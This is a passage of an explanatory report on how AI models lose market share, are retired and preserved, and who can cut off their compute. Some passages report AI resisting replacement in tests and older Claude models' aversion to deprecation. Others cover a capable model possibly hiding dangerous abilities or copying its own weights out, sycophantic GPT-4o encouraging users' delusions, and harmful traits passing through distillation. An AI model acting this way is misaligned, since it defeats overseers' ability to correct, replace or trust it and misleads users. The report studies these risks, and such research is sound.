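Data from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, gives a partial view of more established firms. About half of the firms used only one model in a given month in mid-2025, according to Demirer and colleagues. Most of the others gave more than 90% of their work to one model and seemed to be experimenting with the rest. OpenAI made the only widely used models on Azure at the time, so the data is weak evidence of whether these firms would switch developers.

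Surveys suggest that large companies often change versions but seldom change suppliers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites one in which 66% of enterprise teams had upgraded to a newer model from an existing supplier in the past year, while only 11% had changed supplier. In such companies, a supplier's newer models may displace more of its old versions than rivals' models do, which is the reverse of the pattern on OpenRouter. The figures are second-hand and self-reported, and they don't show how quickly work moved from one model to the next.

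A supplier can lose share even when few customers leave, if those customers add other suppliers. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* also reports that OpenAI's share of enterprise spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. OpenAI's share fell by about 0.3 log points a year, a tenth of the rate at which a typical frontier model version loses share on OpenRouter.

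## How long do models stay in service, and what happens when they are retired?

A model that has lost most of its market share can still serve its remaining users as long as its developer runs it. Developers usually withdraw a model between one and two years after release. They announce the date in advance, and all requests to the model fail after that date.

### Stages and notice periods

Anthropic divides a model's life into four stages: active, legacy, deprecated and retired. An active model has full support. A legacy model gets no more updates, and Anthropic may deprecate it later. When Anthropic deprecates a model, it recommends a replacement and sets the retirement date.

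Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model and emails the customers using it. It also publishes the earliest date it might retire each active model, which is about a year after release. These dates apply only to the platforms that Anthropic operates. Amazon and Google, which also sell access to Claude models, set their own schedules.

OpenAI's notice period depends on the kind of model, according to *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), a study of how software developers respond to retirements. A generally available model should get at least six months, a specialized variant three months, and a preview sometimes only two weeks. The six-month period is a general practice more than a guarantee. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from its developer service in three months. *The GPT-4o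 Shutdown Is January 14* (Digital Matters, 2026), an article on a small technology site, notes that OpenAI gave no reason for the short notice.

In September 2025, Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle* stated that a stable model typically had a retirement date from release. By May 2026, Google Cloud instead announced the date after the next stable version was released. It blocks new access one month before retirement. Kim reports that preview models get at least two weeks' notice.

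### How long models have lasted

The table shows how long ten models stayed in their developers' services for programmers. The release dates for Anthropic's models come mainly from the dates in their full names, which can be slightly early. For example, Opus 3's name contains 29 February 2024, but Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives its release as March. Most of the OpenAI dates come from endoflife.date, a site that tracks when products lose support. The figure for the GPT-4.5 preview is less reliable because it comes from a hobby site, Killed by OpenAI.

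| Model | Released | Withdrawn | Months in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, version of June 2023 | June 2023 | October 2026 | 40 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
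| Gemini 1.5 Pro, first version | May 2024 | May 2025 | 12 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | July 2026 | 7 |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | March 2026 | August 2026 | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | February 2025 | July 2025 | About 5 |

OpenAI's *Deprecation notice*, which Kim calls the largest to date, set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the GPT-4 version in the first row, along with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and other models. Four days after that date, Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that OpenAI had switched off the GPT-4 version, GPT-4 Turbo and older versions of o1.

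Later retirements are only scheduled. OpenAI plans to withdraw GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 and the last versions of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, and Anthropic plans to retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), published by the same technology site on 4 December, still listed both January dates. Developers sometimes change these dates. Google, for example, postponed the retirement of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026.

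Kim cites trackers that put the typical life of a model at 6 to 12 months, down from 18 to 24 months in the past. Part of that drop may come from counting only models that have already been retired. A count through the end of 2026 includes a model released in 2025 only if it was retired within two years, so it leaves out longer-lived models from the same year.

Anthropic's list allows a fairer comparison because the company has retired every model it released before October 2025. The longest time in service fell from 25 months among the six models released in 2024 to 14 months among the five released from February to September 2025. The shortest was 12 months in both groups.

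OpenAI removes models from ChatGPT much sooner than from its developer service. It released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and removed it from ChatGPT the following March, but programmers can use it until April 2027 under the current schedule. OpenAI removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October 2026, less than six months after its release, but programmers can still use it. One likely reason is that a chat app can switch its users to a new model without any work on their part. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, existing conversations continue with a newer model. But when OpenAI removes a model from the developer service, programs that specify it by name stop working until someone edits them.

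### Why it costs money to keep old models

Anthropic says in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that it retires models because the cost and complexity of keeping them available grow roughly in proportion to the number it serves.

Much of this cost comes from memory. To answer quickly, a chip needs to have the model's weights already loaded, and a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. *Prism* (Yu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to run many models on shared chips, found that companies often reserve a group of chips for each model, which sit idle when nobody is using it. In a month of records from the hosting company Novita AI, models were idle more than 70% of the time on average.

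The cost per request rises as a model loses users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one copy of a model runs on eight chips and can answer 1,000 requests an hour. At 100,000 requests an hour, the developer runs 100 fully used copies. If demand falls to 100 requests an hour, the developer still needs eight chips to run one copy, which is idle 90% of the time, so each request costs ten times as much.

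Xiang et al. (2025) found that the least popular 94% of Alibaba Cloud's 779 models received only 1.35% of requests but occupied 17.7% of its roughly 30,000 chips. They used nearly 16 times as many chips per request as the more popular models.

A company could instead load an old model only when someone asks for it. But loading takes several seconds, and if requests alternate between two models on the same chips, the chips can spend more time loading weights than answering. Yu and colleagues built a system that shifts memory between models as demand changes. In their tests, it matched the speed of earlier methods at up to about half the cost.

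The tests covered 58 publicly available models on at most 32 chips, so the savings may not carry over to a company like Anthropic or OpenAI, whose models and traffic are different. Still, the result suggests that the cost of keeping an old model in service depends on engineering as well as on the number of models. A developer can also decide that a model is worth the expense, as Anthropic did when it kept Opus 3 available to subscribers after officially retiring it (see "What outlasts a model's retirement?").

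### What happens to software that uses a retired model

To measure how programmers respond to model retirements, Kim searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for commits (recorded code changes) whose descriptions mentioned moving away from a retired model. The search found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects between 2024 and September 2026. Kim matched 5,139 of them to official announcements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of the matched commits, 3,933 concerned models or services that had already shut down.

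A keyword search also finds commits that aren't migrations, such as edits to a list of available models. Two graduate researchers in Kim's group therefore read a sample of 300 matched commits, half from before the shutdown date and half from after. They worked separately and agreed on most labels. Both judged 62% of the commits to be migrations away from the retired model.

Of the 3,933 commits, 72% came after shutdown, but false matches were more common before shutdown than after it. Kim's correction for this, which uses separate rates for each company, puts 82% of genuine migrations after shutdown, with a 95% interval of 79 to 84%. An example with invented rates shows how the correction works. If 45% of the earlier commits and 80% of the later ones were genuine, every 100 commits would include 28 × 0.45 = 12.6 genuine migrations before shutdown and 72 × 0.80 = 57.6 after it, so 82% of the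 genuine migrations would come after shutdown.

A late migration doesn't always mean a product failed. Among the genuine late migrations in the sample, the researchers classed 40% as repairs to a working product and 14% as tidying up. The other 45% looked like planned changes, with no mention of a failure. In some of those cases, the program may not have been in use, or the programmer may not have described the problem.

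When programs broke, the failure could go unnoticed. Some were written to hide errors from users, and one that identified dog breeds began to answer "Golden Retriever" every time. Repairs were also slow, with only 27% of the late migrations coming within a month of shutdown and 55% within three months.

The median migration changed only two files, because most programmers just had to replace one model's name with another's. Projects with a fine-tuned model needed far more work, adding a median of nearly 700 lines. A fine-tuned model stops working when its base model does, so its owner has to train a new one.

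### Does longer notice help?

After Kim's correction, 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models were late, compared with only 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, a tool for building chatbots. OpenAI gave a full year's notice before shutting down the API. The table groups the shutdowns by notice period and uses the uncorrected figures because Kim gives no corrected ones for most shutdowns. Google's models are missing because the company doesn't publish the dates of its announcements.

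| Notice | What shut down | Migrations after the shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 114 days | Six Claude releases | 79% to 98% |
| 179 to 234 days | Five OpenAI releases | 59% to 97% |
| 365 days | OpenAI's Assistants API | 14% |

Notice of six to eight months seems to have helped only a little, since most programmers still moved late. Kim estimates that multiplying the notice period by 2.7 cuts the odds of a late migration by about three quarters, but this estimate probably depends heavily on the Assistants API, the only case with a year's notice. Unusually, leaving that API meant rewriting part of a program, which may have encouraged people to plan ahead. A year's notice for an ordinary model might work less well.

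A firm retirement date also seems to affect when programmers migrate. In the week after Anthropic retired Claude Haiku 3.5, programmers made 25 times as many fixes as in a typical week before the retirement. There was no similar surge for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had a movable retirement date, and migrations continued at a steady 23 to 29 a week for months.

When a company retires a model, few programmers switch to another company's models. Among the 2,236 commits that named a new model, 8% moved to a different company and another 16% added a second company's model alongside the first. Most of the rest moved to another model from the same company, often its recommended successor. Retirement therefore ends one version's influence, but the company keeps most of that version's remaining users. This is compatible with the finding that rivals take much of a version's market share earlier in its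 life ("How quickly do newer models displace older ones?"), because customers who were willing to switch companies may already have left.

The study covers only public projects whose programmers named the old model when they changed it. Someone who switched early and wrote only "use the new model" isn't counted, which makes the share of late migrations look too high. Programmers who stopped using a model in time but removed its name from the code later also raise the figure. Abandoned projects lower it, because their programs may have failed permanently without anyone recording a change. The study also excludes large companies' private software, so the 82% doesn't measure the share of all AI products that break.

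### GPT-4o: withdrawn, restored and withdrawn again

The retirement of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024, drew the most public protest. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, moved all ChatGPT users to it, and withdrew GPT-4o and other older models from the app without warning.

Some users complained that the change had disrupted their work. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes others who felt they had lost a companion. One wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would bring the model back. He said that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on in their work had been a mistake.

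OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, and Altman said its future would depend on how many people used it. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, just over two weeks later. Its stated reasons were that newer models now had the warmth and creative abilities users had missed, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used.

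The 0.1% of ChatGPT users who still chose GPT-4o each day amounted to about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). That percentage understates the model's popularity among people with access to it, because most ChatGPT users had free accounts and could no longer select it.

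#### Attachment and safety

Critics had described one version of GPT-4o as close to sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and encouraged their beliefs whether or not they were true. Platformer cites two newspaper investigations from August 2025 into the harm this can do. The *Wall Street Journal* examined 96,000 published ChatGPT conversations and found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional claims to users who seemed to believe them. The *New York Times* reported on a man who became convinced that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of his conversation thought he was having a manic episode with psychotic features.

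This evidence can't show how much of the harm came from GPT-4o in particular. The *Journal*'s collection starts in May 2023, a year before the model's release, and vulnerable people may have been more likely to have such conversations with any chatbot.

Users' protests showed their attachment to the model. During a live podcast with Altman in February 2026, a host said that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some users could grieve as they would for a friend. She also thought that a friendly chatbot could help isolated people practise social skills. Other companies' models had similar effects. A few days before GPT-5 came out, about 200 people in San Francisco had held a mock funeral for Claude 3 after Anthropic withdrew some of its models.

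OpenAI did not give safety as a reason for retiring GPT-4o, but Quiroz-Gutierrez connected the two by describing it as an overly agreeable model that the company was determined to shut down. Some users complained that the newer models had extra safeguards that discouraged close relationships with the chatbot.

A safety motive is plausible, but OpenAI kept selling GPT-4o to programmers for months, so it evidently didn't consider the model too dangerous to run at all. It may have worried more about users getting attached to it in an app for the general public. Cost is another possible motive, since OpenAI's wish to concentrate on its most-used models is close to a cost argument.

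#### The remaining access

OpenAI ended each form of access to GPT-4o separately, over nearly a year and a half if the last date holds.

| How people used GPT-4o | When access ended |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, free accounts | 7 August 2025 |
| ChatGPT, paid accounts | 13 February 2026, after a short break in August 2025 |
| Developer service, a chat-only version | Mid-February 2026 |
| Custom chatbots of business and education customers | 3 April 2026 |
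| Developer service, original version of May 2024 | 23 October 2026 |
| Developer service, two later versions of 2024 | 14 January 2027 (scheduled) |

The chat-only version was called "chatgpt-4o-latest". VentureBeat reported that OpenAI gave its customers about three months' notice by email. ChatGPT's voice and image features kept working because they use separate models related to GPT-4o.

Some users kept talking to GPT-4o outside ChatGPT by building their own replacements that connected to it through the developer service, where it was still available. Those who depend on one of the two remaining versions will lose access in January unless OpenAI changes the date. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as a replacement. It costs less per token, but that is unlikely to matter much to people who wanted GPT-4o for its personality.

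## What outlasts a model's retirement?

When a developer retires a model, the weights can survive on the developer's disks or on other people's computers. Newer models may also have learned from the old model's answers.

### Withdrawing, storing and destroying a model

Developers routinely end access to old models, and anyone can confirm this by sending a request and seeing it fail.

Storing a retired model's weights is cheap. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, which would cost $40 a month at an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month. A usable archive also needs the model's design and the code that runs it. Outsiders can confirm that a developer has kept a model only if the developer runs it again. Anthropic still serves Claude Opus 3 to some users, so it must have those weights, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it still has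 the weights of Claude 1, which it retired in 2024.

Destroying a model means deleting every copy, including backups and any held by partners. Companies have mostly reported doing this under pressure from a regulator. An empty disk doesn't prove that no copy exists elsewhere, so outsiders largely have to take the company's word.

### Anthropic's promise to keep its models

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers future models that have significant use only inside the company.

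Anthropic hopes to reduce four downsides of retirement. Users lose models they value, and researchers lose access to models they could still learn from. Some models have resisted replacement in tests, which is a safety risk ("How does the prospect of replacement change an AI's incentives?"). Most speculatively, retirement might harm the models themselves, if they have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

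Anthropic also promised to interview models about their development and use when it deprecates them, and to record any preferences they express about future models, but it did not promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement. It asked Anthropic to standardize the interviews and to give more support to users attached to a retiring model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page.

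Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights would lapse if the company closed. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights in that case. The promise also doesn't guarantee access to the stored models or provide for an outside check that Anthropic still has them.

Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of the Claude app and to programmers who apply. In its interview, Opus 3 expressed a wish to share its thoughts outside answering people's questions. Anthropic suggested a blog, and the model agreed. Anthropic planned to publish the model's essays weekly for at least three months, reviewing them first but not editing them.

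Opus 3 kept a small part of its influence after retirement because Anthropic was willing to pay for it. Anthropic chose this model because many users and researchers were especially fond of it or interested in it, and has not promised similar treatment for others.

Other developers seem to have made no comparable promise. Mowshowitz wrote in November 2025 that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman posted on X in April 2025 that the company would keep GPT-4's weights on a hard drive for future historians, but he mentioned only one model and set no terms.

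### Should a developer keep every model?

Few people dispute the value of old models for research. Comparing them with new ones helps measure progress, and future researchers may have questions nobody has thought of yet. Keeping the weights also leaves the choice open, because a developer can't undo a deletion. Simon Willison, whom Mowshowitz quotes, fully supports archiving weights but can't take seriously the idea that Claude has morally relevant preferences about its retirement.

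#### The risk of theft or escape

In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that the case for keeping weights is considerable, but argues that Anthropic shouldn't have committed to it. Tests before release can miss dangerous abilities, partly because a capable model might hide them, and people have often discovered new abilities in a model months after release. Suppose a widely used model turned out to be extremely good at designing biological weapons. Its developer would need to shut it down quickly. If the developer then kept the weights, someone could steal them, or an AI system could copy them out of the company.

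One of Häggström's readers proposed storing such a model in a secure facility with no network connection. Researchers could study it there until a fixed date, when the developer would delete it. Keeping the model offline would make remote theft much harder, though an insider might still smuggle out a copy.

The safety gained by deleting a retired model's weights also depends on how they would otherwise be stored and what other models can do. While a model is in service, its weights are on many connected machines, so keeping only one copy, offline, already reduces the risk. Deleting that copy would add little safety if the developer's current models had the same dangerous ability and were no better protected, but much more if only the old model had it.

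The 2026 blog essay *Model weight preservation*, from Meditations on Digital Minds, finds Häggström's concern fairly compelling. It considers the reply that an unconditional promise could help people make deals with AI systems whose aims differ from their own. But such a promise would be hard to believe, and the essay suggests that one with safety exceptions would be more credible. These exceptions would answer most of Häggström's objection and still protect the many old models that pose no special danger.

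#### Does storage benefit the model?

The same essay gives a reason to doubt that storing weights does much for a model's welfare, even if models can have welfare. If someone kept your DNA after your death and used it to create people who led happy lives, you would not survive as one of them, and their happiness would not make up for any harm you had suffered. Keeping a model's weights may do just as little for whatever had experiences while the model was running.

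Comparing a model's weights to a person's DNA is imperfect because weights encode most of a model's psychology, whereas DNA doesn't encode a person's. But according to the essay, even an exact double of you in a distant galaxy, with the same psychology, wouldn't enable you to survive your own death.

What outlasts a model's retirement depends largely on what would have the experiences. If it is a particular piece of hardware running the model, a copy on another disk doesn't preserve it, and keeping all the hardware would cost far too much. If it is a single conversation, keeping the weights doesn't preserve it either, because the conversation has already ended. Copying might help if a being can survive in anything it has caused to share its psychology. But a deployed model has many copies, and a single archived file would continue only one line of copying.

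Storing a model's weights could be worthwhile even if it doesn't amount to survival. If better evidence of models' interests emerges, a developer can run an archived model again and try to act on its preferences, which is impossible once the weights are gone. Anthropic claims only that it wants to avoid permanently ruling out options. The essay likewise values the promise mainly as a precedent for more effective measures.

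Asking models about their retirement doesn't settle what they prefer, because their answers vary with the setting. Several people quoted by Mowshowitz doubt that Sonnet 3.6 is neutral about its retirement, and one describes versions of it that reacted to the news with pain and fear. Mowshowitz points out that a conversation with a sympathetic outsider is also a particular setting, and may not reveal a model's true preferences any better than an interview with its developer.

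In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, written on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, Starlight (2026) reports that older Claude models are strongly averse to deprecation and newer ones much less so. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. Training could also explain the change, since Anthropic has said that part of the solution is to train models to relate to replacement more positively. Such training could make their answers calmer whether or not replacement is against their interests.

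### Deletion by order

A regulator can sometimes require a company to delete a model. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has included this requirement in several settlements over the misuse of personal data. Lawyers call the remedy algorithmic disgorgement. *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), a review by the law firm Mintz, quotes Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a commissioner, as reasoning that a company that collects data illegally shouldn't profit from the data or from any algorithm developed with it.

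The FTC first used model deletion as a remedy in 2019, against Cambridge Analytica, which had collected Facebook users' data. In 2021, it settled with Everalbum, the developer of a photo app, over allegations that the company had turned on face recognition automatically for most users and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement gave Everalbum 90 days to delete the models it had built from users' photos. The company, by then renamed Paravision, reported in January 2022 that it had done so. Settlements with the weight-loss company WW and the education company Edmodo also required deletion.

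In December 2023, the FTC announced an order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system, according to the agency, had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The order required Rite Aid to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same.

The FTC may now be less willing to use this remedy. In March 2026, it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had shared users' photos with the AI company Clarifai in 2014. The settlement did not require anyone to delete anything. The day the FTC announced it, commissioner Mark Meador said that people view deletion as one of the more extreme measures, and added that all options remained open (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

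Clarifai certified to the FTC in April that it had deleted 3 million photos of OkCupid users, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). It also told Representative Lori Trahan's office that it had deleted any models trained on them. It didn't answer Reuters' questions about how many models there had been or how long they had been in use. The company had received the photos twelve years earlier, and the public evidence for the deletion is its own statement.

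None of these cases concerned a large language model, but copyright holders have brought several over language models and image and music generators. Courts disagree about whether a model's weights can be an illegal copy. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that they can if the model has memorized a protected work, in this case song lyrics. The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* reports that the court held OpenAI responsible because the company chose the training data and ran the models. The ruling gives copyright holders grounds to seek injunctions and damages. A July 2026 copyright ruling by the same court, which is not yet final, covered the weights of the music generator Suno.

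The High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion days before the ruling against OpenAI. Getty Images claimed that importing and distributing the image generator Stable Diffusion in the UK infringed its copyright. The court rejected this claim, reasoning that the weights don't contain or reproduce Getty's photographs (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

The German approach could conflict with a promise to preserve every model, because if weights count as copies, just archiving them might infringe copyright. In the United States, a judge refused in March 2025 to grant music publishers a preliminary injunction against Anthropic's Claude, according to *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*, an article by the law firm Farella Braun + Martel.

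### Copies that nobody can recall

Some people responded to Anthropic's promise by urging it to publish the weights of its retired models. This would preserve the models more reliably than any company archive, because thousands of people could keep copies. Mowshowitz considers the request unreasonable because publishing the weights would reveal trade secrets. It could also be bad for the models, since anyone could alter them or run them for any purpose.

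*Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial view of what happens to models whose weights are already public. Ollama is a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own computer or a rented server. It has no built-in password protection, so anyone can use it if its owner connects it to the internet without securing it. From February 2025 to February 2026, the researchers scanned the public internet daily for these open servers and queried each one for a list of its installed models. They found about 13,000 servers on an average day and 152,137 different internet addresses over the year.

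Old models were still common on the scanned servers. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and its successor, Llama 3.1, three months later. The scans began about seven months after that and ran for about a year. The standard Llama 3 package appeared on 360 of the 362 days with data. Dividing Xu and colleagues' totals by the number of days gives about 1,400 servers a day with that package and 1,600 with the most common version of Llama 3.1.

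Individual servers came and went much faster. The median address was visible for only five days, and 4.4% appeared on at least 180 days. Llama 3 therefore persisted on open servers largely because people kept setting up new ones with it. Most models did not persist this way, and the median model name appeared on only 18 days.

Owners seldom maintained the servers that stayed online. Xu and colleagues picked five security flaws fixed in a newer version of Ollama and tracked the addresses still running an older one. At most 2.9% had updated by the end of the study. A developer that discovers a problem in an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but these figures suggest that many people running the old one wouldn't install it.

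The scans recorded which models people had installed but not how often they used them. They missed every copy on a private network or a properly protected server, so the actual number of installations is higher. The lifetimes of individual servers are also uncertain, because an address can pass to a new owner and a machine can move between addresses.

### What a newer model can inherit

A model's abilities can also outlast its weights through distillation, in which one model, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. If the student's developer can see the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token, training can minimize

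loss = −Σ p(token) × log q(token)

where p is the teacher's probability, q is the student's, and the sum covers all possible tokens. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. Suppose a teacher completes "Take the tablets with" by giving "food" a probability of 70%, "water" 25% and "milk" 5%. An ordinary training text would contain only one of these words at that point. The teacher's probabilities also show how reasonable the others are, so the student learns more from each example.

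Outsiders usually see only a commercial model's finished answers, but they can train another model on them, a process called distillation. They can do this even after the original model is retired if they saved enough answers beforehand. The new model may acquire only some of the original's abilities and may lack its safeguards. Anthropic warns that illicit distillation lets other developers copy advanced capabilities without building equally strong protections, and says it has cut the rate of such copying by more than 90%.

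#### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student can also pick up traits that nobody could find by reading the teacher's answers. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it generate lists of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on 10,000 of these lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

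Harmful traits passed to students in the same way. Training on insecure code had made another teacher give harmful answers on other subjects too. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the lists it produced. A student trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for students trained on normal teachers' numbers.

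Traits generally passed from a teacher model to a student model only when both started from the same weights. They did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point.

A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from those of the unchanged student by about JΔ, where J records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If training minimizes the squared difference between the two models' outputs, one small step changes the student's weights by

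step = η JᵀJΔ

where η is the learning rate. To see whether the student moves toward the teacher, multiply each weight's change in the student by its change in the teacher and add up the results:

Δ · step = η |JΔ|²

The dot product of the student's step and the teacher's weight change can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher's change. Suppose a model has one output and two weights, the teacher's change is Δ = (0.3, 0.1), the gradient of the output is J = (1, 2), and the learning rate is η = 0.1. Then JΔ = 0.5 and the student's step is ηJΔ × J = (0.05, 0.10). Both of the student's weights move in the same direction as the teacher's did, even if the input has nothing to do with the trait.

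The argument fails if the student starts from different weights, because the difference between the two models' outputs no longer comes from Δ alone. It also covers only small changes and doesn't predict how much of a trait will pass on, though the experiments show that the effect can be large.

Hidden traits are more likely to pass between versions of a model from the same developer than between rivals' models. If a developer trains a new version on an old one's answers and both share a base model, the new version could pick up a fault that no filter would catch. A rival's model trained on the same answers, but built on a different base model, would mostly learn what the answers contain. Building the new version on a newly trained base model should also stop hidden traits from passing on.

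Deleting a faulty model may not remove its faults from models that learned from it. The Everalbum settlement covered models developed "in whole or in part" from users' photos. That wording could arguably include a student model trained on a deleted model's outputs, but the regulator would have to know the student model existed to enforce it.

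## Who can take away the compute or permission a system needs?

A hosted model, which runs on a company's servers and answers requests over the internet, works only while it has chips, electricity, a network connection and legal permission. Different people control each of these, and any of them can stop the system without changing its weights.

### What a hosted model depends on

| What the model needs | Who controls it | How they can withdraw it |
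|---|---|---|
| Chips | The developer or cloud company that owns them | Give the chips to another model or close a customer's account |
| Electricity | Utilities and grid operators | Cut or ration power to the data centre |
| Network access | Internet providers, cloud companies and app stores | Block traffic or remove an app |
| Permission | Governments, and the organizations that use the system | Ban it, limit what it may do or stop using it |

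The effect of a withdrawal depends on the alternatives. Suppose a developer spreads a model evenly across three cloud companies. If one closes the developer's account, the developer loses a third of its capacity but can move the work to the other two if they have room. A national ban applies to all three, but only in that country.

Some of these powers are meant for short interruptions. Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, requires large new users of electricity, such as data centres, to install equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect them in an emergency. A model loses users permanently only if the interruption lasts long enough for them to switch to alternatives.

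OpenAI says some developers may be able to keep using a model after its official shutdown date by paying for dedicated computing capacity. It also reserves the right to retire a model with less notice than usual if safety or legal compliance requires it.

### OpenAI closes Sora

Developers often retire an old model to free chips for a new one (see "How long do models stay in service, and what happens when they are retired?"). OpenAI went further with Sora and gave up a whole kind of product. On 24 March 2026 it announced that it would close the video app and the service for programmers, and Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reported that ChatGPT would not offer video generation either.

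OpenAI cited focus and compute as its reasons for shutting down the Sora video app. A spokesperson told Engadget that demand for compute was growing and that the Sora team would now work on simulating the physical world for robotics (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*). The company also said it had to make trade-offs on products that are expensive to run, according to CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch*.

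Sora had already been losing popularity. The app topped the iPhone download chart soon after its launch in September 2025 but had fallen out of the top 100 in the United States by January, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026). Download rankings don't measure how much existing users use an app, but CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Sora's popularity was waning. The chip shortage alone doesn't explain the closure, because high costs and falling demand also made Sora an easy product to cut.

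According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, users of OpenAI's video app and website had about a month before they lost access on 26 April, and programmers had six months. OpenAI offered neither group a substitute, so anyone who still wanted AI video had to use another company's generator, such as Google's Veo.

### Microsoft cuts off an Israeli military unit

A cloud company can also withdraw services from one customer while still selling them to others. On 6 August 2025, the *Guardian*, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

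Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. He said the review had found evidence that supported parts of the reporting. The review covered Microsoft's own business records but not the customer's data, which limited what it could find. Microsoft's other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, continued.

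Microsoft took seven weeks to decide. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands within days of the August article, and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. If so, Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance but probably interrupted it only briefly. Stored recordings are easy to move, but an organization that has built its software around one company's AI models would find it harder to switch providers.

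### The US government and Anthropic

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a defence agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the military used the model.

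In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to agree and said he would otherwise label the company a supply chain risk and shut it out of government work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government, to obtain Claude without Anthropic's limits on its use. A government can therefore threaten both to remove a model and to keep it running against its developer's wishes.

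After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. The deadline was therefore 2 September.

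#### How fast the Pentagon stopped using Claude

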